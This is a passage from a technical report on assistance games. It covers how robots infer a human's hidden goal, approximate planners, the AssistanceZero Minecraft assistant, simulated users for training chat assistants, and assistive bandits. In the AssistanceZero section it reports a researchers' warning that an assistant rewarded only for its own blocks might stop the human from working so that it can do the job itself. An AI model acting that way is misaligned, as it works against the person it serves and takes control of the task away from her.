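Here $b$ is the robot's belief before she acted. The new belief is below 1 if the robot gave the rival goal any prior probability, and making the human more rational can't raise it, because the formula already assumes she is perfectly rational. If $k = m$, the robot learns nothing. With more than two goals, the robot drops those for which her action was not optimal, divides each remaining goal's prior probability by its number of optimal actions, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

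In the two-step kitchen, once the robot has added meat, a literal cook who wants a sandwich adds bread, while one who wants soup adds bread or tomatoes. So $k = 1$ and $m = 2$ for the sandwich, and seeing the cook add bread raises the robot's belief in the sandwich from $b$ to at most $2b/(1+b)$, which is less than one half if $b$ is below one third. The robot switched from the matching plan to the tomato plan, which ruins every sandwich, at the same threshold.

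Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example with the same numbers, in which a human and a robot are building one of two shapes. They have already stacked one block on another. The human will add the next block and the robot will add the last. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the taller L shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the human wants the low shape and the robot gives that goal a probability of 0.2. If she adds a block at the side, the robot raises the probability only to one third, so it puts its own block on top and completes the L. If she puts her block on top, the robot adds one at the side and again completes the L. She can't get the low shape either way, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible in the short term.

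The limit applies to a single action. If a longer task let her repeat an equally informative action, each repeat would double the odds, and three would raise the robot's belief from 0.2 to two thirds. Repeating the action doesn't help if the robot has already done something it can't undo, or if the two goals have equally many optimal actions.

### One round of teaching

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac escape the limit with a short chain of level-k reasoning. It has four players:

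- H0 is a literal human, who chooses as if she were working alone.
- R1 is a literal robot. It interprets actions as H0's and usually, but not always, picks the best response.
- H2 is a pedagogic human, who chooses by predicting what R1 would do next.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which interprets actions as H2's and picks the best response.

The real robot behaves as R3 and only imagines the other three. In the block task, each correctly placed block earns 1 and each misplaced one costs 1. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in the low shape, and R1 is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 1$. After a block at the side, R1 also builds at the side 34 percent of the time. After a block on top, it builds at the side 88 percent of the time. H2 can therefore expect these rewards:

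| Her block | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A perfectly rational H2 builds at the side if she wants the low shape and on top if she wants the L. When R3 sees a block at the side, it knows she wants the low shape and completes it.

The calculation depends on R1 making mistakes. If R1 always chose its best response, a human who wanted the low shape would earn 0 from either action and one who wanted the L would earn 2 from either, so neither would prefer one action to the other. A little noise in R1 breaks both ties in a useful direction. As that noise decreases, her preference weakens and she must be more rational to act on it. When the robot's prior is below one third, the $\beta$ she needs grows exponentially with R1's $\beta$.

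The signal is less reliable when the human is noisy. In the example above, a block at the side raises R3's belief in the low shape from 0.2 to 0.31 if her $\beta$ is 1, to 0.71 if it is 5 and to 0.95 if it is 10. A literal robot's belief can never exceed 0.33.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning produces an optimal pair of policies if the game is action-separable. In an action-separable game, no action is best for H2 under more than one goal, and each of H2's best actions, followed by the robot's best response, leads to as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

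The theorem holds because no two goals share a best action, so R3 can identify the goal after one move. That move signals the goal without reducing the pair's reward, so the pair gets as much reward as a fully informed pair would, which is the most any pair can get. Strictly, the theorem describes the limit in which the human and R1 both become perfectly rational.

The paperclip game meets neither requirement. A paperclip has infinitely many possible values but the human has only three actions, so she must use the same action for different values. Sending the right message can also require her to give up some reward on her own move.

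An algorithm can check both requirements directly for any particular game. Given the reward a fully informed pair could get, the check takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

The chain also helps a pair settle on one of several competing conventions. In the kitchen, it starts from a literal cook, who adds bread for a sandwich, so adding bread, rather than waiting, becomes the signal for a sandwich. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac liken the outcome to a Schelling focal point, an option that people choose without discussion because it stands out.

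Their simulations cover only the block task with two shapes and involve no human participants. As the simulated human becomes more rational, the literal robot's belief levels off at the ceiling, while the pragmatic robot's belief passes one half and approaches certainty, even when it starts at 0.01.

### Which mistake is worse

All of this assumes that the human really does teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two ways a robot can be wrong about that. Write $U(H, R)$ for the expected payoff of a human and a robot, with the subscript $L$ for literal, $P$ for a pedagogic human and $G$ for a pragmatic robot. In any game with a shared payoff,

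$$U(H_P, R_G) \ge U(H_P, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_L) \ge U(H_L, R_G)$$

Each inequality follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The literal robot is a best response to the literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot can't improve the result either. A pragmatic robot with a literal human is therefore never better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. The human need not be rational for this to hold, as long as her teaching doesn't make a literal robot do worse than it would with a literal human.

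A pragmatic robot risks reading too much into an action. In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot watches a person walk and tries to infer whether grass is allowed, knowing that pavement always is. If grass is allowed, a literal person picks either at random, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If a literal person happens to take the pavement, a literal robot that started at even odds infers a two-thirds chance that grass is forbidden, while a pragmatic robot becomes certain of it because it assumes the person is pedagogic.

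Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile data from Ho and colleagues. Each robot watched a person's path and guessed which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was true. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did worst with people who were not trying to teach. Even with people who were trying to teach, it was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot was more accurate with simulated humans who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the real teachers must have differed from the model.

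Part of the explanation is that some of them hardly taught at all. The pedagogic model fit only 70 percent of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In a simulation where 70 percent of humans taught and the rest were literal, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90 percent, so this does not explain the whole result. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in unidentified ways, and that the literal robot handles these better.

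A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the teachers' moves far better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic model, but the pragmatic robot inferred the teachers' goals no more accurately when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting actions and yet worse for inferring goals.

The proof uses an invented data set with two goals and three actions, one of which people take under both goals. The better predictor matches the frequency of every action exactly, but it leads to worse inferences about the goal because the robot assumes that the two goals are equally common, while one is twice as common in the data. The worse predictor overstates how often people with the common goal take the shared action, and this error happens to cancel the error in the robot's prior. With the right prior, the better predictor would also give better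 inferences. Even so, better prediction does not guarantee better inference in general, because a model can also predict many details that have no bearing on the goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan in a single paragraph. They argue that even if the robot's model is inaccurate, a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does and so gives her more control over the result. They thus change the standard of comparison from accuracy to control. They don't test their claim on people.

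The block task shows that both papers can be right. The following arithmetic is original to this report. Suppose the robot knows that a fraction $p$ of people, less than one third, want the low shape. A literal robot always builds the L, so it is right for $1-p$ of people whether or not they teach. A pragmatic robot is right for everyone who teaches, but for only $(1+p)/2$ of literal people, because half of those who want an L happen to build at the side.

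If $p$ is 0.2, the literal robot succeeds 80 percent of the time with either kind of human. The pragmatic robot succeeds every time with pedagogic humans and 60 percent of the time with literal ones, so it does better on average only if more than half of people teach. If $p$ is 0.05, about 89 percent would have to teach. If $p$ is above one third, the two robots behave identically. The more lopsided the robot's prior, the better the literal robot does on average. But it never builds the low shape, whereas a person who learns the pragmatic robot's convention can get either shape.

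The weight we should give to control depends on whether people would learn the convention. The tile experiment can't show whether they would, because its participants never saw how their pupil reacted. In an assistance game, a person who wanted an L and got the low shape would see that the robot had misread her block, and could put the block on top next time.

### Training the human instead

Milli and Dragan suggest that helping people teach may work better than building elaborate assumptions about them into robots, and that a simpler robot could be easier to teach. Recent evidence supports the first suggestion. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) used a robot that imitates demonstrated movements and does not infer a goal. They first tested which demonstration style it learned best from, then taught that style to ten novices with an augmented-reality headset that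 gave feedback on the path, grip and speed of each movement. Ten others practised the same tasks without the feedback.

Afterwards, everyone gave new demonstrations without help. Robots that learned from the trained group had success rates 63 percentage points higher on block tasks and 55 points higher on a longer task. Two months later, with no further training, the advantage was 24 points in a task with an obstacle and 39 points in handling unfamiliar fruit. Every demonstration from both groups completed its task, so the groups differed in how well they taught rather than in whether they could do the task. Since Sun and colleagues kept the learning algorithm fixed, the teaching skill might not carry over to a robot that learns differently.

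*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to people who give feedback by comparing options. It reports that training people to judge by a particular rule brought their choices close to what the learning algorithm assumed, while changing the question had a weaker and less consistent effect.

If the human won't teach, the robot can still act so that her next action reveals her goal. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that steers towards situations in which people with different goals would act differently, although its designers must give it plausible policies for each goal. In the kitchen, if the robot could add both the meat and the first slice of bread before the human moved, a literal cook would have only one useful ingredient left to add, either bread for a sandwich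 or tomatoes for soup.

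## Approximate planners for large problems

Exact value iteration slows down sharply with each added ingredient, so larger problems need planners that look for a good plan rather than the best one at every possible belief. Malik and colleagues put the generalised update into two standard planners of this kind, and both still account for how the human reacts to the robot's intended plan. Laidlaw and colleagues later solved far larger problems, but only by ignoring that reaction.

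### Planning at a sample of beliefs

A robot that starts at even odds will hold only some of the beliefs that exact value iteration plans for. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) keeps a finite set of beliefs and the best plan it has found for each, so it never stores more plans than beliefs. To extend the set, for each belief it simulates one step of every robot action and adds the resulting belief that is furthest from those already in the set.

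In the version by Malik and colleagues, the planner uses the alpha-vectors of the later plans to compute the human's Q-values, and turns these into the probabilities of her actions. If $B$ is the set of sampled beliefs, they bound the largest error in the planner's values by

$$\eta \le \frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\epsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards, and $\epsilon_B$ is the greatest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one, measured by summing the absolute differences in probability. The bound therefore shrinks as the sample gets denser, but it is loose. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 400 times $\epsilon_B$. Even with two recipes, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 could take about 4,000 evenly spaced beliefs for each arrangement of food. The proof also doesn't cover a Boltzmann-rational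 human, for the reason given earlier.

In an ordinary POMDP, PBVI saves time by choosing the best later plan for each observation separately, which works because the robot's later plans don't affect how likely each observation is. But the probability that a human partner adds bread depends on what the robot would do if she added tomatoes instead. Malik and colleagues' published update formula still chooses each plan separately, and it computes her reaction to each later plan as if the robot would follow that plan whatever she did.

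Suppose the robot has added meat in the two-step kitchen and knows that she wants soup. If it were going to add tomatoes next whatever she did, bread and tomatoes would be equally good for her, so the formula gives bread a probability of one half. If it were going to add bread whatever she did, only tomatoes would work, so the formula gives tomatoes a probability of 1. These add up to a value of 1.5 for the soup, which can't be worth more than 1. The pseudocode refers to the robot's full plan instead, so the experiments may have avoided this problem. Choosing all the responses together would be correct, but it would bring back many of the combinations that PBVI is supposed to avoid.

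Malik and colleagues ran standard PBVI and their adapted version for an hour each on the cooking task. With three or four ingredients, both reached the maximum value of 0.9025. With five, standard PBVI found a plan with a value of 0, while the adapted version reached 0.9025 with five, six and seven. The maximum is 0.95 squared, which is the value of a guaranteed success two steps away if the discount factor is 0.95.

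When they varied the number of recipes instead, the adapted version reached 0.67875 with four recipes and the standard version reached 0.45125. These are about three quarters and exactly one half of the maximum, as one would expect if the adapted version's plan could complete three of the four recipes and the standard version's only two.

### Searching by simulation

Monte Carlo tree search simulates many games from the present situation, mostly trying the moves that have done well so far. POMCP is a version for POMDPs. Each simulation starts by drawing a hidden state, such as a recipe, from the robot's belief. The search then moves down a tree of possible histories. At each history, it chooses the action with the highest sum of its average result and a bonus for rarely tried actions. When it reaches a history that isn't in the tree, it finishes the game with random actions and uses the total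 reward to update the averages along its path. The robot's belief at any point in the tree is the collection of states from the simulations that passed through that point.

POMCP handles many states well but many actions badly. With four ingredients and four recipes, the coordinator described earlier has 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 joint actions, so 30,000 simulations would try each one fewer than ten times on average, even at the first step. The adapted version has five robot actions, each followed by one of five human actions.

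To predict the human's action, the adapted search keeps a running estimate of her Q-values for each reward parameter. After a simulation in which she wanted $\theta$, it makes the update

$$V_\theta(h a^R a^H) \leftarrow V_\theta(h a^R a^H) + \frac{G - V_\theta(h a^R a^H)}{N_\theta(h a^R a^H)}$$

where $h$ is the history, $G$ is the total reward from that point on, and $N_\theta$ counts how often a human who wanted $\theta$ has taken this action here. The simulated human knows which recipe the search drew for her, looks up the estimates for that recipe and chooses accordingly, with a bonus for exploration.

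Early in the search, a cook who wants soup is as likely to start with bread as with tomatoes. If the robot tends to respond to bread with more bread, her estimate of bread's value falls and she shifts to tomatoes. Tomatoes then become stronger evidence that she wants soup, which can change the robot's best response. The cook's choice and the robot's response depend on each other, and the search adjusts both by trial and error.

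Malik and colleagues prove that, given enough exploration, the bias in the estimated value shrinks in proportion to $\log N / N$ after $N$ visits. The proof treats the human's true Q-values as fixed, although they change as the robot's choices change during the search. It also doesn't explain why the human's and robot's policies should converge to the best pair when other pairs may also be self-consistent.

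With four ingredients and four recipes, the adapted search achieved an average value of 0.631 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.429 for standard POMCP. FV-POMCP, a variant for teams whose members can see each other act, reached 0.511. The reported margins are wide (0.221 for the adapted search and 0.183 for standard POMCP), so larger games provide clearer evidence. With two recipes and six or seven ingredients, only the adapted search could solve the task. One of the cooking problems that Malik and colleagues solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

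They also tried a game in which a scientist and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover towards rocks, and only the scientist knows what each kind of rock is worth. The five-by-five grid had four rocks. Once the rover could make more than one move per turn, both rival methods ran out of memory. The adapted search found the optimal policy within two hours when each side had two moves per turn.

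Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reduce computation further by assuming that the robot will know the goal for certain after the human's next action. The planner then needs values only for a fully informed pair and doesn't have to track beliefs in later steps. This is exact in the action-separable games described earlier but usually too optimistic elsewhere. The planner also assigns no value to learning more later, because it assumes the robot will already know everything after one step.

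### A house that only the human can see

All these problems have a short list of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, but only the human can see the design. Either player can move, wait, break a block or place one of several types, which gives over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose one for each incorrect one. The houses come from an earlier project in which people designed them freely, and the test houses never appear in training.

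The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging out a foundation, with little idea of what the house looks like, but adding decorations requires much more specific knowledge.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning. PPO runs many episodes and adjusts a neural network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Working alone, a simulated human completed 70.8 percent of the house on average and took 200 block actions. With a PPO assistant, the simulated human completed 71.6 percent and took 203 actions, and the assistant's net contribution was zero.

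They attribute this to noise in the reward. The reward depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and an assistant that doesn't know the goal will sometimes lose points even when it makes a sensible guess. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. Premature help is a more general problem. *MindZero* (2026), which tests assistants on a smaller block-building task, notes that late guesses limit how much an assistant can help, while early wrong ones can lead to large penalties.

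Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a training signal for choosing the right block type raised its share of the house to 7.2 percent. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward change alters the problem in a potentially dangerous way, because an assistant that earns points only for its own work may have a reason to stop the human from working so that it can do the job itself.

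### How AssistanceZero plans

Their solution, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can see the whole board. In Minecraft the assistant doesn't know what the human will do next or which blocks are correct, so its network has to predict both. The network reads the history of play and has four outputs, or heads:

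- a policy head, which suggests promising assistant actions;
- a value head, which estimates the total future reward;
- a goal head, which gives the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- a human-action head, which predicts what the human will do next.

Each simulation in the tree search then runs as follows.

1. At history $h$, the search picks the assistant action that maximises
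$$Q(h, a^R) + c\,\pi(a^R \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{b} N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a^R)}$$
where $N$ counts earlier visits and $\pi$ is the policy head's suggestion. The second term favours suggested actions that the search has rarely tried.
2. It draws a human action from the human-action head and works out where the blocks will be.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goals that the goal head considers possible:
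$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$
where $h'$ is the history after both actions.
4. When it reaches a new history, it asks the network for a value estimate and uses this to update the averages on the way back up.

In Minecraft the reward splits into a part for each player, so the search can score them separately. It scores the human's block with the goal prediction from after her move, because her choice is evidence about the house. It scores the assistant's block with the prediction from before the move, because the assistant has no private knowledge that its action could reveal. This makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

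After each batch of play, training moves the policy head towards the actions that the search visited most and the value head towards the rewards that followed. The other two heads learn from the true house and the human's actual moves, which the simulator can supply. The goal head tended to overfit to recent houses, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, removing that penalty reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25 to 18 percent. The assistant did not help when it had no memory of past play.

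With the same simulated human, AssistanceZero raised completion to 79.8 percent, built 27 percent of the house itself and cut the human's block actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well at test time using only the policy head, without search, so the network had learned during training what the search found. Laidlaw and colleagues believe the method works because it separates learning to predict from learning to act. Adding goal prediction to PPO's training did not produce their best PPO assistant, so prediction alone doesn't seem to be enough.

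### The reaction that drops out

AssistanceZero makes this progress by fixing the human model before training, whereas Malik and colleagues' planners recalculate the human's choices for each plan the robot considers. The simulated human can react to blocks the assistant has already placed, but not to blocks the assistant is about to place. Any fixed human policy reduces the problem to an ordinary POMDP, so the difficulties with pruning and commitment that arose for noisy humans disappear.

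Laidlaw and colleagues cite Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to justify a human policy that depends only on the state and the goal. But the optimal human policy in that earlier result also depends on the robot's belief, which lets the human teach the robot. Someone who knows that the assistant will complete any wall she starts could place one block of each wall and move on. The human model that Laidlaw and colleagues eventually chose plans as though the assistant will do nothing, and under that assumption there is no benefit to leaving walls for the assistant to finish.

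They report that the assistant understands "pragmatic communication" and learns from corrections. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the human breaks one block, and the assistant removes the rest of the extra layer. A literal reading of the human's action is enough to explain this, because a broken block is good evidence that the intended house has no block there.

### Learning a human model from data

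If the human model stays fixed, the assistant can only be as good as that model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two came from reinforcement learning and tried to maximize reward. One used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational human, and the other used AlphaZero.

Three networks learned by behaviour cloning, which means they were trained to predict the action a person took in each situation. The data came from five people building houses in 18 recorded sessions, nine solo and nine with an experienced player helping. One network learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions and one from both.

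The last three models combined each of these networks with a tree search. This technique, called piKL, comes from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), which applied it to chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy. A piKL player maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the imitation policy $\tau$. The penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance that gave Boltzmann choice its effort cost earlier. For a single decision with known Q-values, the solution is

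$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,\exp\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

This is Boltzmann choice with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, except that it starts from human habits instead of random choice. Suppose the imitation network gives the right block, worth 1, a probability of 0.6 and a wrong block, worth −1, a probability of 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the piKL player chooses the right block 92 percent of the time. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that a large $\lambda$ keeps the player close to the imitation policy.

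In the table, prediction error is the average $-\log$ probability that a model gave to the action a person took, so lower is better. The last three columns give the share of the house completed when building alone.

| Human model | Error, person alone | Error, person with helper | After 5 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
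| Cloning, solo data | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloning, assisted data | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloning, all data | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, solo data | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted data | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| piKL, all data | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximising models are far too fast and predict people very badly. With natural logarithms, an error of 12.23 means that the PPO model typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 1 in 200,000, while the best cloning model gave it about 15 percent. PPO's poor predictions are a reason for caution about Boltzmann models in large tasks, though Laidlaw and colleagues report only one noise setting, and a setting fitted to the recordings might have done better.

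The cloning models predict individual moves best but build much too slowly. Small errors accumulate and take the model into situations its training data didn't cover, where it makes more errors. Cloned players are also weaker than the people they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

The piKL models predict slightly less well than the cloning models they are based on, but come much closer to human pace, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the balance between reward and imitation with human pace in mind. The model trained on all the data completed 60 percent of the house in five minutes when reward was given more weight, and 36 percent when imitation was given more weight.

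They then trained one assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall and the reward-maximising models the worst. For the rest of their experiments, they used the assistant trained with the piKL model based on all the data.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) had used a similar method for the cooperative card game Hanabi. It used piKL to imitate players of different skill levels and then trained a partner to respond to them. Unlike AssistanceZero, it also kept the partner's own policy close to human play so that it would not drift from human conventions.

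### Sixteen people and three assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the finished assistant with sixteen people. Each person built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player. The researchers varied the order of the conditions between participants to balance out the effect of practice, and told them nothing about the assistants.

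Participants rated helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0, with 90 percent confidence intervals extending 0.3 to 0.5 on either side. Participants also needed significantly fewer block actions to finish with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). Many were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections and said that the imitation-trained assistant did not help at all.

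The rival imitation-trained assistant first learned from 10,000 simulated episodes to predict, without seeing the goal, what a builder would do. It then learned to copy an expert helper from only nine recorded sessions. In simulation it built 2.9 percent of the house, even after a search through 540 combinations of training settings. AssistanceZero used the same small set of recordings to build a human model that it could practise with indefinitely. The comparison therefore shows that simulated practice makes good use of scarce data, but it is weaker evidence of how an imitator would do with plenty of data.

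The participants also had an easier role than most people who need help. They could see an exact blueprint of the house, which came from the same collection as the training houses. People with only a rough idea of what they want might give the assistant much less consistent evidence.

### Simulated users for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to apply the same idea to chatbots. Messages would replace block moves, and a written description of a task would serve as the hidden reward parameter. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, because it would start out unsure of the goal and be rewarded for the whole conversation.

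By 2026 several groups were training assistants in this way. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a conversation as a POMDP whose state combines the messages so far with the user's hidden goal. A language model prompted to act as the user writes the user's replies.

As in Minecraft, the result depends heavily on the human model. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small language model as assistants, using different simulated users and keeping everything else the same. Some of the simulated users were language models prompted to play a person, and another was fine-tuned on what real people wrote to chatbots. Each simulated user was given the goal of the conversation, but the assistant wasn't. Two other language models, which were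 also given the goal, scored the conversation afterwards.

Suh and colleagues then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and pick the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing user won 51 percent of its comparisons with the untrained original, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58 percent against the original and 57 percent against the assistant trained with the role-playing user.

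The assistant trained with the role-player had learned to suit that partner. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with the role-player but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored 88.7 with the role-player, although it had never trained with it, and 82.5 with the fine-tuned user. Giving role-players a personality helped somewhat on a benchmark of real requests, but making them larger did not. A larger fine-tuned user did produce a better assistant.

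*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reviews research that found language models slip back into assistant habits when they play users. These simulated users write long, polite messages and cooperate more than people do, which makes the assistants being tested look better than they are. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found that assistants did worse with a more realistic simulated user trained on real people's messages.

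*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports more favourable results. Every assistant it compared improved on the original after training, whichever simulated user it had practised with. But it scored the assistants on their responses to a set of instructions. In Suh and colleagues' study, the role-play-trained assistant also beat the original on a benchmark, winning 55 percent of comparisons, but had no advantage with real people.

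These projects borrow the assistance game's structure more than AssistanceZero's algorithm. Suh and colleagues used an algorithm related to PPO, without tree search. This approach may succeed where PPO failed in Minecraft because a language model already contains a lot of information about what people are likely to want, so it doesn't have to learn this from a noisy reward.

Another approach avoids inferring the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used only existing text to train a coding assistant to increase the user's ability to bring about the changes she wants. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time. It made 38 percent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted a larger share.

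A simulated user also goes out of date. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on conversations from 2023 and 2024 with two older chatbots. Their assistant still came out ahead with a second simulated user based on other chatbots and a different period, which suggests that some of what it learned will last. But they point out that a simulated user has to stay realistic as the assistant changes during training. People change how they ask for things once they learn what an assistant can do, while a simulated user trained on their old habits keeps asking in the old way.

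## When the human is still learning

A person who uses a robot every day learns how it behaves, and she may also learn what she likes. The modified Bellman update can't plan for her while she is still learning what she likes, because it assumes she knows which recipe she wants. Her choices depend on what she has tried so far, and the robot influences what she tries.

As noted earlier, the planner can handle a learner who follows a known rule and doesn't look ahead by adding her memory $m$ to the state. Its model of one step becomes

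$$P(x', m', a^H \mid x, m, \theta, a^R) = \pi^H(a^H \mid x, m)\; T(x' \mid x, a^H, a^R)\; L(m' \mid m, x, a^H, a^R, x', \theta)$$

The human's policy $\pi^H$ depends on her memory but not on $\theta$, because she can't act on a preference she hasn't discovered. Her learning rule $L$ does depend on $\theta$, because $\theta$ determines how much she enjoys the result. $L$ also depends on the robot's action, so the planner can weigh how much she learns from an action against its immediate reward.

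### A person who doesn't know what she likes

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study the simplest version of this problem. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a game in which a player repeatedly picks one of $N$ arms. Each arm pays random rewards with an average that the player doesn't know. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

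1. The human asks for an arm, based on the arms pulled and the rewards received so far.
2. The robot hears her request and pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The human sees which arm the robot pulled and receives the reward. The robot never sees the reward.

Suppose a robot makes a drink every morning for someone who is still working out whether she prefers tea or coffee. It hears what she asks for but can't tell whether she enjoyed the drink.

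The usual measure of success is regret, the reward that the pair loses by not pulling the best arm every time. If arm $k$ pays $\mu_k$ on average, the best arm pays $\mu^*$, and the robot has pulled arm $k$ a total of $T_k(t)$ times by round $t$, the regret is

$$\bar{R}(t) = \sum_{k} (\mu^* - \mu_k)\, T_k(t)$$

A person who knows what she likes but sometimes asks for the wrong drink is easy to help. The robot just makes whatever she has asked for most often. Suppose her requests are independent, she asks for arm $i$ with probability $f_i$, and she asks for the best arm $j^*$ more often than any other. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret never exceeds

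$$\sum_{i \neq j^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\big(\sqrt{f_{j^*}} - \sqrt{f_i}\big)^2}$$

For example, if coffee is 0.3 better than tea and she asks for coffee 90 percent of the time, the pair loses at most 0.75 in total, however many cups the robot makes. Without the robot, she would keep losing an average of 0.03 per cup. If she asks for coffee only 60 percent of the time, the limit rises to about 15. A player who has to discover the best arm from rewards can't guarantee any such limit, because for some values of the arms her regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

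### How a robot can trap a learner

The same rule can fail badly with a learner. The robot makes whichever drink she has asked for most often, and settles ties in favour of her latest request. Suppose she knows that coffee is worth 0.5 to her. Tea is new to her, and a cup is worth 1 four times in five and 0 otherwise, so tea is better on average. She is a greedy learner, meaning that she always asks for the drink with the best average so far. She tries tea first and gets a bad cup, so her average for tea is now 0. The next day she asks for coffee, the robot makes it, and she never tries tea again.

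This happens at least one time in five, and the pair then loses 0.3 on every later cup. Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner paired with this rule can get stuck this way. More requests always help the robot when the person is noisy, because a slip today doesn't affect what she asks for tomorrow. But a learner's bad luck affects all her later requests, so counting them only makes the robot more confident in the wrong drink.

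The robot can avoid the trap by occasionally making each drink regardless of what she asks for, at ever longer intervals, and making her most frequent request the rest of the time. In the example, the extra cups raise her average for tea towards 0.8, and she starts asking for it. Chan and colleagues prove that with this schedule the average loss per round falls to zero for anyone who asks most often for the arm with the best average so far.

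A trained robot found a similar strategy in a variant where it moves first, either pulling an arm itself or letting the human choose. It began by pulling all the arms about equally, which gave the human a good estimate of each arm's reward. It then let her choose for a few rounds and watched. For the remaining rounds, it pulled the arm that her choices indicated was best. Chan and colleagues call these phases explore, observe and exploit. A robot trained with a person who already knew the best arm skipped the first phase, since she had nothing to learn.

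### A poor learner who is easy to help

A person who plays well alone isn't necessarily easy to help. Win-stay-lose-shift is a strategy for games with two possible rewards, 1 and 0. After a 1 the player stays with the same arm, and after a 0 she switches to another at random. If coffee is good 70 percent of the time and tea 40 percent, she switches away from coffee after 30 percent of cups and from tea after 60 percent. In the long run she drinks tea a third of the time, so her average reward stays 0.1 per cup below what she would get by always drinking coffee.

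With a robot, this player can do as well as anyone. She asks for the same drink again if it was good and for a different one if it was bad. The robot can therefore infer from her request exactly what reward she received, and can follow any strategy that it could follow if it saw the rewards itself.

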